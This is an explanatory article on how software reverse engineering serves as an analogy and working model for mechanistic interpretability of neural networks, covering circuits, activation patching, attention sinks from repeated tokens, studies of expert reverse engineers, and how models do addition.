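# Software reverse engineering as a model for mechanistic interpretability

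## Programs, neural networks and the origin of the comparison

Mechanistic interpretability, a branch of artificial intelligence research, is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Software reverse engineering is the older practice of working out what a program does when its source code is unavailable. Interpretability researchers have compared the two since at least 2020, and the most common definition of their field comes from this comparison. In December 2022 the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda published *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, his notes from a call in which he and the reverse engineer Itay Yona compared working methods.

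### From source code to binary

Programmers write source code, in a language such as C, partly for the machine and partly for each other. A colleague who reads `balance = balance - fee` can see that the code charges a customer. The processor doesn't need the names "balance" and "fee". A program called a compiler translates the source code into a binary, the machine-readable form that a computer runs. In the binary, the line becomes a few instructions that fetch the number at one address, subtract the number at another, and store the result.

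The translation discards much of the information in the source code. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026) lists the losses as variable names, function names, comments and much of the information about types (whether a stretch of memory holds a whole number, say, or a piece of text). Structure is also lost. Loops and if-statements become jumps from one instruction to another. A customer record with named fields becomes a set of fixed distances from a starting address, a loss that *Behavioral Containment* (2026), a paper on finding known flaws in binaries, also describes. Compilers also rearrange code to make it faster. They may copy the body of one function (a named, reusable block of code) into another function that calls it, so that a single function in the binary holds code from several in the source.

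Vendors then commonly strip the binary, deleting its table of function names without changing how the program runs. *SK2Decompile* (2025), a paper on recovering source code with language models, gives an example. Before stripping, an analyst sees names such as `deadlock_search` and `increment_cycle_stats` and can guess that the code deals with deadlocks in a database. Afterwards, the analyst sees placeholders such as `sub_FFB80`, which a tool generates from memory addresses.

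Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK* that compiling can't simply be reversed, because it is many-to-one. Two programmers can write different source code that compiles to the same instructions, and no one can then tell from the binary which version was the original. Decompiling turns a binary back into something like source code, and the realistic aim is readable code that behaves the same way.

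According to Nanda's notes, Yona considers the first step back easy. That step produces assembly, a human-readable listing of a binary's individual machine instructions, mostly by looking up which bytes stand for which instruction in a known table for the processor. It is slightly harder than that suggests. *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (2026), a comparison of decompilers, explains that the tools need heuristics to find where functions begin and where some jumps lead. Software still does this step routinely, but nearly all the work of understanding the program remains. An instruction that adds 5 to a register, one of the processor's small storage slots, is clear by itself, but whether the 5 is a delivery charge or a margin in pixels depends on what the rest of the program does with the result. Yona says the files usually range from a few megabytes to hundreds of megabytes.

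Decompilers such as Hex-Rays and Ghidra go further and rebuild loops, types and function boundaries. Shimane and colleagues sorted 394 studies of decompilation and found that conventional program analysis still dominates the recovery of control flow, while machine learning is used mostly to recover names, polish output and translate directly into source code. This division seems to follow from what compiling destroys. A tool can reconstruct a loop from the pattern of jumps, but almost no trace of a name remains, so a person or a model has to guess it from what the code does. Kohli and colleagues warn that a language model making such guesses can produce clean, readable code that subtly changes what the program did.

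### Weights, activations, features and circuits

A neural network resembles a stripped binary in that a computer can run it but a person cannot readily read it. Its weights are the numbers that determine what it computes, and they are fixed by the end of training. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. A training procedure sets the weights by starting from random values and repeatedly adjusting them to improve the network's outputs, so nobody chooses them one by one.

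Activations are the intermediate numbers that a network produces while processing an input. They change with each input, while the weights stay fixed. In a simple case, a neuron (one unit in a layer of the network) multiplies each activation from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero. If two earlier neurons have activations 2 and 3, and the weights are 0.5 and −0.2, the new neuron's activation is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If the second weight were −1, the total would be −2, so the activation would be zero. A large network does an enormous number of these calculations.

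Researchers already have the equivalent of an assembly listing for a neural network. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) observe that researchers can look up every weight and activation, but that it is difficult to find out what the values represent. They add that neuroscientists would greatly value the same access to a brain. Nelson Elhage, a software engineer with some reverse engineering experience, described his work at the AI company Anthropic in similar terms in *Transformers for software engineers*, on the blog Made of Bugs. He could trace a model's execution step by step, but he did not have the algorithms and the names he wanted.

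Two further terms describe what researchers hope to find in the listing. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, often as a direction in its activations, meaning a particular weighted mixture of neurons. In the simplest case, a single neuron represents the feature. A circuit is a set of connected network parts that carry out an identifiable computation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) illustrated both with InceptionV1, an image classifier. One family of features in InceptionV1 consists of neurons that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron responds to a different orientation, and together they cover the full circle. The circuit behind one of these neurons is surprisingly easy to understand. Earlier, cruder curve detectors feed into the neuron through a five-by-five grid of weights, and the strong positive weights lie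 along the shape of a curve. The neuron therefore becomes active when short pieces of curve line up into a longer one.

To check this reading, the researchers set a network's weights by hand to match their account of the circuit, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the trained ones. This is good evidence that people can sometimes read weights, but it covers only a small part of one vision model. In a talk the same year, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well. He also said that no one understood any non-trivial network as a whole.

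### How the comparison became a definition

Olah also coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) trace the term's history and find that he compared networks to code as early as 2015. By 2020 most interpretability work on images produced saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered most for an output, and Olah wanted a name that would distinguish the study of circuits from this work. He opened a talk that year by asking whether anyone could reverse engineer a neural network. He asked the audience to picture a program in which variables such as `is_dog` and `is_wheel` were each set equal to a row of question marks.

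Voss and colleagues made the comparison explicit in February 2021, likening understanding a network to reverse engineering a large compiled binary, with weights in the place of assembly instructions and neurons roughly in the place of registers or variables. That December, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defined mechanistic interpretability as the attempt to reverse engineer the computations of transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, much as a programmer might try to "reverse engineer complicated binaries into human-readable source code". Saphra and Wiegreffe count this as the first explicit definition of the term.

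The results fell well short of the definition. Elhage and colleagues analyzed networks with at most two layers, compared with 96 in GPT-3. These networks contained only attention, the component that moves information from one word's position to another. The researchers left out the other main component of a transformer's layers because they had made much less progress with it, and they wrote that fully reverse engineering large models was still a very long way off.

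The wording is still in use, and the organisers of a 2024 workshop on the subject used something close to it. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that the definition places no limits on method, and that researchers now apply the label "mechanistic" to almost any inspection of a model's internals, or simply to work by people from a certain community. A paper with the word in its title may therefore not involve any reverse engineering. A stricter usage requires causal evidence showing which internal step produces which effect on the output.

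### Olah's table and the number of possible inputs

On 27 June 2022 Olah, by then at Anthropic, published an informal essay, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. He called the analogy with programs "quite a deep" one and set it out in a table. The version below simplifies his wording slightly.

| Computer programs | Neural networks |
| --- | --- |
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
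| Binary | Weights |
| Processor, virtual machine or interpreter | Architecture |
| Program state or memory | Activations in a layer |
| Variable or memory location | Neuron or feature direction |

The architecture is the fixed plan of a network: how many layers it has and which operations each one performs. Weights are useless without it, just as a binary is useless without the kind of processor it was compiled for. Other pairings are possible. In his blog post, Elhage likens the layers to instructions and the weights to operands, the numbers that instructions work on. His version makes clear, as the table does not, that a standard transformer carries out the same sequence of operations on any text of a given length, and only the numbers differ.

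Olah used the table to attack a problem about scale. One way to understand a system is to try it on everything it might meet. For a language model this is hopeless, as a little arithmetic shows. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and GPT-3 has a vocabulary of about 50,000. Each position in a prompt can hold any of them, so the number of different prompts of 100 tokens is

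50,000¹⁰⁰ = (5 × 10⁴)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰.

A billion computers, each testing a billion prompts a second since the beginning of the universe, would have got through fewer than 10³⁶ by now. Most possible prompts are gibberish, but Olah, who once favoured considering only realistic inputs, argues that even these are far too varied. For example, an arbitrary object could enter a natural photograph from any side. Two other approaches mostly avoid the problem rather than solve it. Researchers can study toy models, which are small networks trained on simple tasks so that people can understand them in detail, or they can study a large network's behaviour only near one input.

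Reverse engineers face the same explosion and get past it. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible pairs of inputs, but nobody needs to test them, because a person who understands the one instruction that does the addition knows what will happen in every case. Code is a finite description of behaviour over a vast space of inputs, and Olah argues that weights are too. How the numbers of prompts and weights grow matters more than whether they are finite, since 10⁴⁷⁰ is finite too. Going from 100 tokens to 200 squares the number of prompts, to about 10⁹⁴⁰, and adds few weights or none. A person reading GPT-3's 175 billion weights at one per second would need some 5,500 years, but computers and a division of labour can help with a task of that size.

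The argument shows that people can understand a system with an astronomical number of inputs without testing them all, since programmers do so every day. It gives no reason to think that people can read a network's weights, and Olah acknowledges this when he writes that the parameters describe the network "if we can somehow understand them". Even a short, complete description of a system may not be enough to answer a particular question about it. For example, cryptographers design hash functions, which scramble data into a fixed-length code, so that someone with the full source code cannot work out which input gives a chosen output. Programs may also be easier to understand than networks because people wrote most of them in a form that others could follow, which training does not guarantee. Olah hopes to understand networks by splitting activations into parts that make sense separately, as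 reverse engineers split memory into variables. He expected the work to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large and complicated program.

### The post of December 2022

Nanda came to the call with Yona from interpretability, having worked with Olah at Anthropic and co-authored the 2021 paper. On the podcast AXRP, around the time he was moving from independent research to Google DeepMind, he called the question of what mechanistic interpretability is "annoyingly fuzzy" and then answered it with the analogy of a compiled binary. He now leads DeepMind's interpretability team. By July 2025, when Robert Wiblin interviewed him, he no longer hoped to reverse engineer models completely.

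Yona was an expert in reverse engineering software and hardware. According to the AI Security Forum, he researched the security of language models at Google DeepMind and AI21 Labs and started an interpretability research community of more than 300 people. He later published in the field, including a 2025 paper, listed by ML Anthology, on what happens inside language models when a token repeats.

The post went up on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, on 26 December 2022. Nanda wrote it but credits the insights to Yona and takes responsibility for any mistakes. The text consists of notes from the call and a list of Nanda's own takeaways, and the two deserve different kinds of trust. The notes record how one experienced practitioner describes his craft, and Nanda marks part of the workflow as Yona's personal habit. The takeaways are Nanda's guesses about networks,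 and he admits to bias because the advice matched how he already thought. He writes "I have no idea if it is analogous" about whether the expert's mindset carries over to interpretability.

Reverse engineers rarely try to decompile a whole program. They choose a question and look for the relevant code by running the program and by spotting motifs, which are recognisable patterns that occur mainly in one kind of computation. Experts reason from abstractions and educated guesses, while beginners get lost in detail. Both fields combine static analysis (studying code or weights without running them) with dynamic analysis (running the system on chosen inputs and watching its internal state). According to Yona, the biggest difference is that software stores its inputs in standard, familiar formats, whereas finding out how a network represents anything takes a lot of work. Nanda also proposes taking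 toy models apart, extracting their motifs, and searching for those motifs in larger networks.

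## Choosing a question and finding the part that matters

Nanda's notes describe how Yona chooses a question and then finds the few functions in a binary that bear on it.

### Planning the work

Yona starts with a mind map. He puts the goal in the middle, such as getting a system to accept a wrong password, and breaks it into sub-goals and then smaller ones. One branch might be to skip the password comparison, another to change the stored password. He roughly estimates how much effort each branch would need and how likely it is to succeed, picks one, and predicts how long it will take.

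He then spends most of his time on that branch. Each morning he writes a question in a research diary and tries to answer it by the evening, and the answer usually suggests the next day's question. He adds stray ideas to the map so they don't break his focus. When the predicted time runs out, he returns to the map and again picks the most promising branch, even if he still has ideas for the old one. He may well go back to a branch he left earlier.

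Yona includes the time limit because he thinks it is hard to tell, partway through, whether the solution is close or the whole branch is a waste of time. Partial progress is only weak evidence that the solution is close. He compares the procedure to A*, a search algorithm that always extends the route with the lowest sum of distance covered and estimated distance left. The comparison depends on good time estimates, and he wants a procedure that is good enough rather than optimal.

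The notes include no test of this routine against others, but nothing in the routine depends on software, so an interpretability researcher could adopt it unchanged. The time estimates would probably be its weak point, since people have far less experience reverse engineering networks than programs.

### Running the program before reading it

Once he has chosen a branch, Yona runs the program on many inputs to get a sense of what it does. He forms rival hypotheses about how it works inside and looks for inputs on which they predict different results. Web hacking gives a simple example, because the hacker can't see the server's code. Suppose the hacker wants to know whether text typed into a box ends up in a query in SQL, a common database language. An ordinary name would produce the same page either way. A backtick could break the query, so a server error would make it more likely that the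 text ends up in one.

Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2020), in *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, interviewed 16 reverse engineers with at least three years' experience. Thirteen recreated a recent project while the interviewer watched and asked questions. The other three showed an exercise program because their real work was confidential. The interviews lasted about 70 minutes on average.

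Votipka and colleagues distinguished three phases in the reverse engineers' work. In the overview, 15 of the 16 reverse engineers listed the pieces of text in the program and the library functions it uses. In sub-component scanning, they skimmed the promising parts for motifs. In focused experimentation, they tested particular hypotheses and took the results back to the scanning phase. Thirteen ran the program in this last phase. Nine read code line by line, but the researchers never saw anyone read more than 50 lines that way.

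These engineers mostly began with static methods and finished with dynamic ones, while Yona's account puts running the program near the start. The difference is smaller than this suggests, because seven of the 16 also ran the program during the overview. Others had practical reasons not to. One was studying the software of a cheap camera and expected that setting up an emulator would take too long, whereas anyone can start Photoshop, Yona's main example.

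A network with public weights is more like Photoshop in this respect. Running it takes a few lines of code, but reading its weights without any clue is very hard, so Yona's order seems the better one to copy. The interviews don't show which order works better on software, because they did not measure success and the counts cover only what each participant happened to show or mention.

### Finding code by a motif and its caller

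Yona's first example of locating code is a program that handles images. He knows before looking that it must do standard things such as storing the height and width and decompressing the file. Decompression uses a lot of floating-point multiplication (multiplying numbers that can have a fractional part), which is rare elsewhere and easy to spot in assembly. If he finds a large block of these instructions, and the code that handles input images calls that block, he concludes that it's very likely the decompression code.

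A calculation with invented numbers shows why he wants both clues. Suppose 2 of the program's 1,000 blocks do decompression, so the odds that a randomly chosen block does it are about 1 to 500.

- The image-handling code calls both of these blocks and 5% of the others. This clue multiplies the odds by 20, to 1 to 25, or a probability of about 4%.
- Both blocks, and 1% of the others, are full of floating-point multiplication. This clue alone multiplies the odds by 100, to 1 to 5, or about 17%.
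- Together the clues multiply the odds by 2,000, to 4 to 1, or 80%.

The last step assumes that the clues are independent among the other blocks, and they may not be. Image-handling code may also call routines that resize or sharpen a picture, and these can multiply fractions. If a fifth of the other blocks that image-handling code calls multiply fractions, the second clue multiplies the odds by only 5, and the probability falls to about 17%. A sensible reverse engineer would then read a little of the block before relying on the guess.

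Interpretability researchers combine clues in a similar way. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Each head is a unit of attention with its own pattern of which positions it draws on. The researchers wanted to know how the model produces "Mary" as the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

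Three heads near the end looked important. On sentences of this kind, they put an average of 59% of their attention on the correct name. The researchers also passed names through each head's weights, as if the head attended to nothing else, and the same name came out among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. Together, these results suggest that the three heads copy the name to the output, and the researchers called them name mover heads.

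Researchers collect such evidence with hooks, which are small functions attached to a point in the network. On each run, a hook receives the activations at that point and can record or overwrite them.

The conclusion is less secure than in software, because a familiar pattern in a network may have an unfamiliar function. Induction heads, for example, are well studied and normally help to continue a repeated sequence, but Wang and colleagues found that here they signalled that a name had occurred twice.

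### Following an error message back

The second example is about making Photoshop run without a serial number. Entering a wrong number produces a pop-up, which the program creates by calling a Windows function named MessageBoxA. Yona sets a breakpoint on every call to this function, so that a debugger pauses the program when it reaches one. Then he enters a wrong number and sees which breakpoint stops the program.

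The debugger can now show the call stack, the list of functions that have started but not finished, each of which called the next. At one end is the function that draws the pop-up, and further along might be one that reports errors and one that responds to a click on "OK". The serial check may have already finished and left the list. But the function that called it is probably there, along with the branch that leads to the error message, so the reverse engineer can search a handful of functions instead of a huge program.

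One engineer in Votipka and colleagues' study, who had 21 years' experience, also started from a pop-up but then used a static method. He searched the disassembled code for the pop-up's text, a notice that the free version had limited features, because he expected to find a licence check nearby.

In a language model, the place to start is the logits, the scores the model gives every possible next token. Wang and colleagues asked which heads directly affected the gap between the scores for "Mary" and "John". They ran the model on the original sentence, but replaced what one head sent directly to the output with what it sent when the sentence contained three unrelated names. Only a few late heads, including the name movers, made much difference.

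The researchers then went one step further back and asked which heads determine where the name movers attend. They found heads that steer attention away from the repeated name and, working back from those, heads that detect the repetition. The finished circuit has 26 heads. It finds the names, discards any that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left.

This is probably the closest thing to following a call stack, but it is weaker evidence. The machine itself records the stack, so a function that appears on it did call the next one. A network has no such record. Every head runs on every prompt and adds its result to a shared total, so the researchers had to infer the chain from changes in the output, averaged over many sentences.

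The circuit also leaves out the non-attention parts of each layer, although the model failed at the task when the researchers removed all of those parts after the first layer. The three-step procedure also gives no answer when both names occur twice, so such a sentence would be a good test in Yona's sense.

### Patching and ablation

The experiment on the name movers is a refined form of activation patching. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining such methods to non-experts, describes the basic version in three runs:

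1. Run "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and save the activations.
2. Run "The Colosseum is in", which gives "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite the activation at one layer and position with the saved one.

If the answer moves towards "Paris", the activation carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Researchers repeat the third run for many layers and positions.

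Ablation, a cruder method, replaces the activation with zero or an average to see what breaks. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends patching in most situations. Ablating a part can disturb all the information it carries, including the language of the prompt and the kind of sentence, while patching changes only what differs between two prompts.

The direction of the patch also matters. A researcher can put a bad activation into a run that works, or a good one into a run that fails. Suppose that an answer depends on two parts:

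| | Bad activation in one part of a working run | Good activation in one part of a failing run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both parts are needed | Answer breaks | Answer stays wrong |
| Either part is enough | Answer survives | Answer recovers |

Someone who tries only one direction can therefore miss both parts. This happens in GPT-2 small, where backup heads copy the name only after researchers ablate the regular name movers. The backup heads are like a second licence check that runs only when someone deletes the first. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that backups compensate for about 70% of a lost contribution, so a head that contributes 10 units would appear to contribute 3.

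Patching and ablation can also give conflicting results, as *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for an idealised model. Suppose a model scores "Rome" 1 point higher than "Paris", and two parts each contribute 0.5 to that lead. Removing either part leaves a lead of 0.5, so neither appears necessary. But if a patch makes either part contribute 1 to "Paris" instead of 0.5 to "Rome", the lead becomes 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and the answer flips, so that part appears sufficient.

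Even a part that passes several tests may not do what its label suggests. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) studied sums with clock times in a Qwen model. Ablating a set of five heads damaged performance on these sums far more than on other tasks. Restoring the leading head's activations on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage.

This head seems to carry broader information about the context than which operation to perform. When Quirke moved its activations from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt, the score of the addition answer rose by 1.21, but it rose by 1.34 when the activations came from a prompt that asked for the same operation as the target. Quirke ran the full version of this test on only about half of the planned combinations of model and task, and does not rule out that another part of the model selects the operation more cleanly.

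### Why language models fail to repeat a word

Yona's own research on networks includes a case that goes from a symptom to a repair. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) explains why some models drift into unrelated text when a user asks them to repeat one word over and over. The paper does not claim to follow the 2022 workflow, so matching the two is an interpretation. Finished papers also leave out most dead ends, so this one can't show whether the mind map and the time limits helped.

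Like the pop-up, the failure is visible in the output. Yona and colleagues looked first at attention, mainly in LLaMA-2, a model from Meta with public weights. In models of this kind, the first token of a text receives a very large share of the attention, whatever the token is. Researchers call it an attention sink. When the text was a long run of "the", the repeated tokens received about as much attention as the first token of a normal sentence, which gave the researchers something to trace.

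They next looked at the norm of each token's activations, meaning the overall size of the list of numbers. In early layers, the first token has a far larger norm than ordinary tokens. The norms of repeated tokens grew with the number of repeats until they were similar to the first token's.

To find the source, the researchers ranked neurons by how much each added to the first token's activations, then set the top candidates to zero. In LLaMA-2, they identified neurons 7890 and 10411 in layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero). The ablation sharply reduced the large norms of both the first token and the repeated tokens, which is good causal evidence that one mechanism produces both. In other models, different neurons had this role. The effect appeared after about 1,000 repeats in LLaMA-2, 450 in LLaMA-1, and about 4,000 in LLaMA-3.

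The remaining question was why these neurons would treat the thousandth "the" like a first token. At each position, an attention head computes a weighted average of vectors called values, one from the token at that position and one from each earlier token. The first token has no earlier tokens, so it gets back its own value, v, while later tokens in ordinary text get a mixture. In LLaMA-2, the first layer's heads increase this difference because they give little weight to a token's own position whenever there is an earlier one to attend to.

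Now put k ordinary tokens in front of n copies of one word. If the ordinary tokens have a total weight of p and an average value of u, the last copy receives

p·u + (1 − p)·v = v + p·(u − v).

Each token's weight is at most some constant divided by n, so p shrinks towards zero as the number of copies grows. With equal weights, five ordinary tokens and 500 copies give p = 5/505, or about 1%. The result is almost exactly v, which is what the word would produce alone at the start of a text. Information about position doesn't change this, because in these models it affects the weights and not the values. Yona and colleagues prove that the last copy's representation converges this way through all the layers of a transformer, and they observed it in LLaMA-2's first attention layer with 500 copies.

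The repair is a hook on neuron 7890. While the model reads the prompt, the hook replaces the neuron's value at every later position with its value at the second token, where ordinary text creates no sink. It does the same for each new token, and the first token keeps its sink. Reverse engineers patch programs similarly. One participant in Votipka and colleagues' study altered a piece of malware so that its check for a debugger always returned false.

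To see what else the repair changed, the researchers ran three models on five standard tests before and after it. The changes in score, in points, were:

| Test | LLaMA-1 7B | LLaMA-2 7B | Mistral 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | +0.12 | +0.97 | −0.83 |
| HellaSwag | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| TruthfulQA | −1.83 | +0.24 | −1.11 |
| WinoGrande | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
| AI2-ARC | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.51 |

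Yona and colleagues call the differences negligible. That seems fair for LLaMA-2, but Mistral's scores fell on all five tests, and LLaMA-1's fell nearly two points on TruthfulQA. The scores have no margins of error, so it is hard to tell whether these drops are noise.

The researchers note that, of the models they studied, only LLaMA-2 showed this behaviour in the first attention layer, and that even there some words, such as "dust", never produced sinks. They also note that the repair blocks one consequence of the confusion but doesn't remove the cause, which lies in how this type of transformer averages over earlier tokens.

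Later work supports the general explanation. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found neuron 7890 largely through static analysis. They ran LLaMA-2 to see at which layer the sink appears, then identified the neuron by its unusually large weights, without using repeated words. When they forced the token at position 10 to attend only to itself, that token became a sink.

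*Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports that in two other models, Qwen3-4B and BLOOM, repetition makes every position resemble a sink token. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) tested five models and found that changing the first token's position information made little difference, while unmixed values were associated with very large activations. When they repeated tokens, the effect was clear in three of the models but weaker and less regular in Mistral and Pythia, and they leave the reason open.

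## From detailed study to educated guesses

Yona's way of locating code depends on good guesses, and he thinks this is where experts and beginners differ most. Beginners waste a lot of time tracing every detail, such as which register a value moves to next. Experts ask what a piece of code is for and what its main variables are, and look closely only when they have found a part that matters. Yona tries to think in C, as the original programmer probably did, because the compiler and the operating system add a lot of irrelevant complexity to the assembly. He compares this to chess, where a beginner has to check whether each piece is protected, while a strong player sees it automatically and can think about strategy.

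He thinks a reverse engineer has to understand details such as registers and loops, but in his experience many people who understand them never switch to working from the top down. Those who do switch often learn by sitting with a mentor who is willing to skim, guess and move on. For a course, he would start with small problems that contain a deliberate clue, then remove the clues, and later add obstacles such as partly encrypted code.

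Lawrence Chan, who worked with Nanda on modular addition (discussed below), objected that this account leaves out a stage. He borrowed three stages of learning from the mathematician Terence Tao. People new to a field reason in broad terms without knowing the details. They then learn the rigorous details and get bogged down in them. Eventually they return to broad reasoning, but now they can check it against the details. Chan thinks experts mostly notice the return to broad reasoning, so they discourage newcomers from detailed work, and newcomers who follow this advice keep making ungrounded guesses.

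Yona strongly agreed. Most of the people he had known already understood the machine but lacked the skill to use that knowledge in research, so his advice was for them. Nanda linked to Chan's comment in the post and wrote that he didn't want to put anyone off rigorous work. He was also unsure whether he and his colleagues were at Chan's first stage or the third when they reasoned about networks. That doubt seems reasonable, because a wrong guess about a network can go unnoticed for a long time, whereas someone who guesses wrongly about a password check soon finds out when the program still rejects the password.

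### Experts and novices at work

In *RE-Mind*, Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues (2022) recorded 72 people as they analysed two small programs. They recruited students from reverse engineering courses and members of leading hacking-competition teams. The task was to find the input that makes each program print a success message. A website showed the assembly in blocks, which are short runs of instructions that execute together, and blurred every block except the one under the mouse pointer. This let the researchers measure how long each person looked at each block.

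| | 33 experts | 39 novices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean time for both programs | 92 minutes | 340 minutes |
| Blocks never opened, out of 155 (median) | 24 | 6 |
| Blocks dismissed after one look of under two seconds | 22% | 7% |
| Mean number of visits to blocks | 1,368 | 4,326 |
| Share of time on irrelevant functions, program 1 | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Share of time on irrelevant functions, program 2 | 8.3% | 8.6% |

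The difference in time between experts and novices is partly circular, because the researchers used time to define the two groups. They counted participants as experts if they took no longer than 172 minutes, the time of the slowest participant who reported reverse engineering often or usually. The participants' own reports of how often they reverse engineered are better evidence that more practiced people are faster. Mean times fell from 301 minutes for those at the bottom of a four-point scale of practice to 86 minutes for those who reverse engineered often and 40 minutes for the three people at the top.

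The block counts partly support Yona, since experts opened fewer blocks and dismissed more of them at a glance. But 61 of the 155 blocks were irrelevant to the solution, so an expert who skipped 24 blocks still opened at least 37 irrelevant ones.

How experts and novices divided their time fits his claim less well. If experts were fast mainly because they knew what to ignore, they should have spent a smaller share of their time than novices on irrelevant functions, but they didn't. Mantovani and colleagues suggest that novices spent so long on the difficult code that the irrelevant code made up only a small share of their total time. That may be right, but a simpler reading is that experts were roughly three to five times faster at nearly everything.

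Twenty blocks held up novices but not experts, and most had fewer than six instructions. Six of them contained uncommon instructions, and seven worked with data structures in memory. People learn about such instructions and structures in Chan's middle stage, so the study arguably supports his objection at least as well as Yona's claim.

The order in which participants explored the program had no statistically significant link to solution time. Most started at the beginning of the program and followed its calls, and some started at the success message and worked backwards. A few novices went through the functions one by one, which no expert did. Experts were also less likely than novices to skim the whole program first.

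These results may not carry over to ordinary work. The programs had only 146 and 207 lines of source code, so skipping code saved little, and the researchers excluded debuggers and decompilers. Yona relies heavily on running a program, and he usually works on files of many megabytes.

### From toy models to real ones

Nanda's plan for interpretability follows Chan's order. Researchers would take small systems apart in detail, then use the intuitions they gained to make guesses about large ones. In 2022 he thought the field was still mostly in the detailed phase. He proposed five steps:

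1. Choose a behaviour to explain.
2. Train a toy model to do it, as simple as possible while still a good simulation of the real model.
3. Study how the toy model does it.
4. Extract the core patterns, or fingerprints, of the mechanism.
5. Scan the real model for these fingerprints, and treat a match as non-rigorous evidence.

His example of success was the induction head. Suppose a model reads "red lamp old door red". If it has picked up the repetition, it should predict "lamp". Two attention heads do this together. The one in an earlier layer looks one position back from every word, so it records at "lamp" that "red" came before. When the second "red" arrives, the induction head, which is in a later layer, looks for a position with that record, finds "lamp", and copies it to the output. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) summarises the pair's general behaviour as completing the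 pattern A B … A with B.

Researchers can recognize an induction head by an attention pattern that follows from its mechanism. If a model is given the same random string of words twice, an induction head should attend, during the second copy, to the word that came after the current word in the first copy. Using random text rules out most other explanations for this pattern. On AXRP, Nanda said that he and his colleagues found this circuit in two-layer models and then in every transformer they looked at, up to about 13 billion parameters.

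This is good evidence that studying small models can reveal something about much larger ones. It doesn't quite test the five steps, because the small models were general language models and the researchers discovered the behaviour while studying them. A match also doesn't establish what a head is for. In GPT-2 small, for example, induction heads helped to signal that a name had occurred twice.

### Addition on a clock

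Nanda named two open cases: a toy model of superposition (storing more features than a network has dimensions) and his own work on modular addition. Modular addition wraps round, as on a clock, where five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Nanda had found that a one-layer transformer trained on such sums represents numbers as angles. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30°, so 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°. They add up to 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, or 2 o'clock.

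The network doesn't store the angles themselves. It stores the cosine and sine of each one, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. Two standard identities give the coordinates of the sum:

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(a + b) = sin a · cos b + cos a · sin b = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

The point (0.5, 0.87) lies at 60°. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between its point and this one. The correct answer, 2, gets a score of 1, but the answers 1 and 3 each get 0.87, which leaves little room for error. A second circle, on which each hour is 150°, solves this. The answers 1 and 3 each get −0.87 there, so the correct answer totals 2 over both circles and no other answer totals more than 1.

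Researchers now call this the Clock algorithm. One sign of it is that a neuron's input should be a wave in the first number plus a wave in the second. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports a near-perfect match to this formula in a small model that performs modular addition as part of a larger task.

Language models mostly do ordinary addition, where the total doesn't wrap round but the last digit does, returning to 0 after 9. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on sums of numbers up to 260, until it answered 99.7% correctly. For 15 + 93, some parts of the model gave higher scores to numbers near 108, while others did so for every even number or every number ending in 8. These scores rise and fall in waves with long and short periods, and only 108 scores high on all of them.

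To test this causally, the researchers filtered waves out of the model. Without the long waves in the non-attention layers, accuracy fell to 36%, and wrong answers were typically off by 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still right. Without the short waves in the attention layers, accuracy fell to 78%, and wrong answers were off by less than 6.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found similar structure in three models of 6 to 8 billion parameters that had no extra training on sums. The models represent a number with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, plus a straight line for its size. The researchers fitted this shape to GPT-J's activations. Patching in the fitted version raised the correct answer's score by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations. In GPT-J, attention heads bring the two numbers together, layers 14 to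 18 build the representation of the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

This is strong evidence that the model uses the circles, but it doesn't show that the model applies the identities above. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that it does, but write that they could not isolate that step. So the representation from the toy model reappears in larger models, but how they do the central calculation is still a guess.

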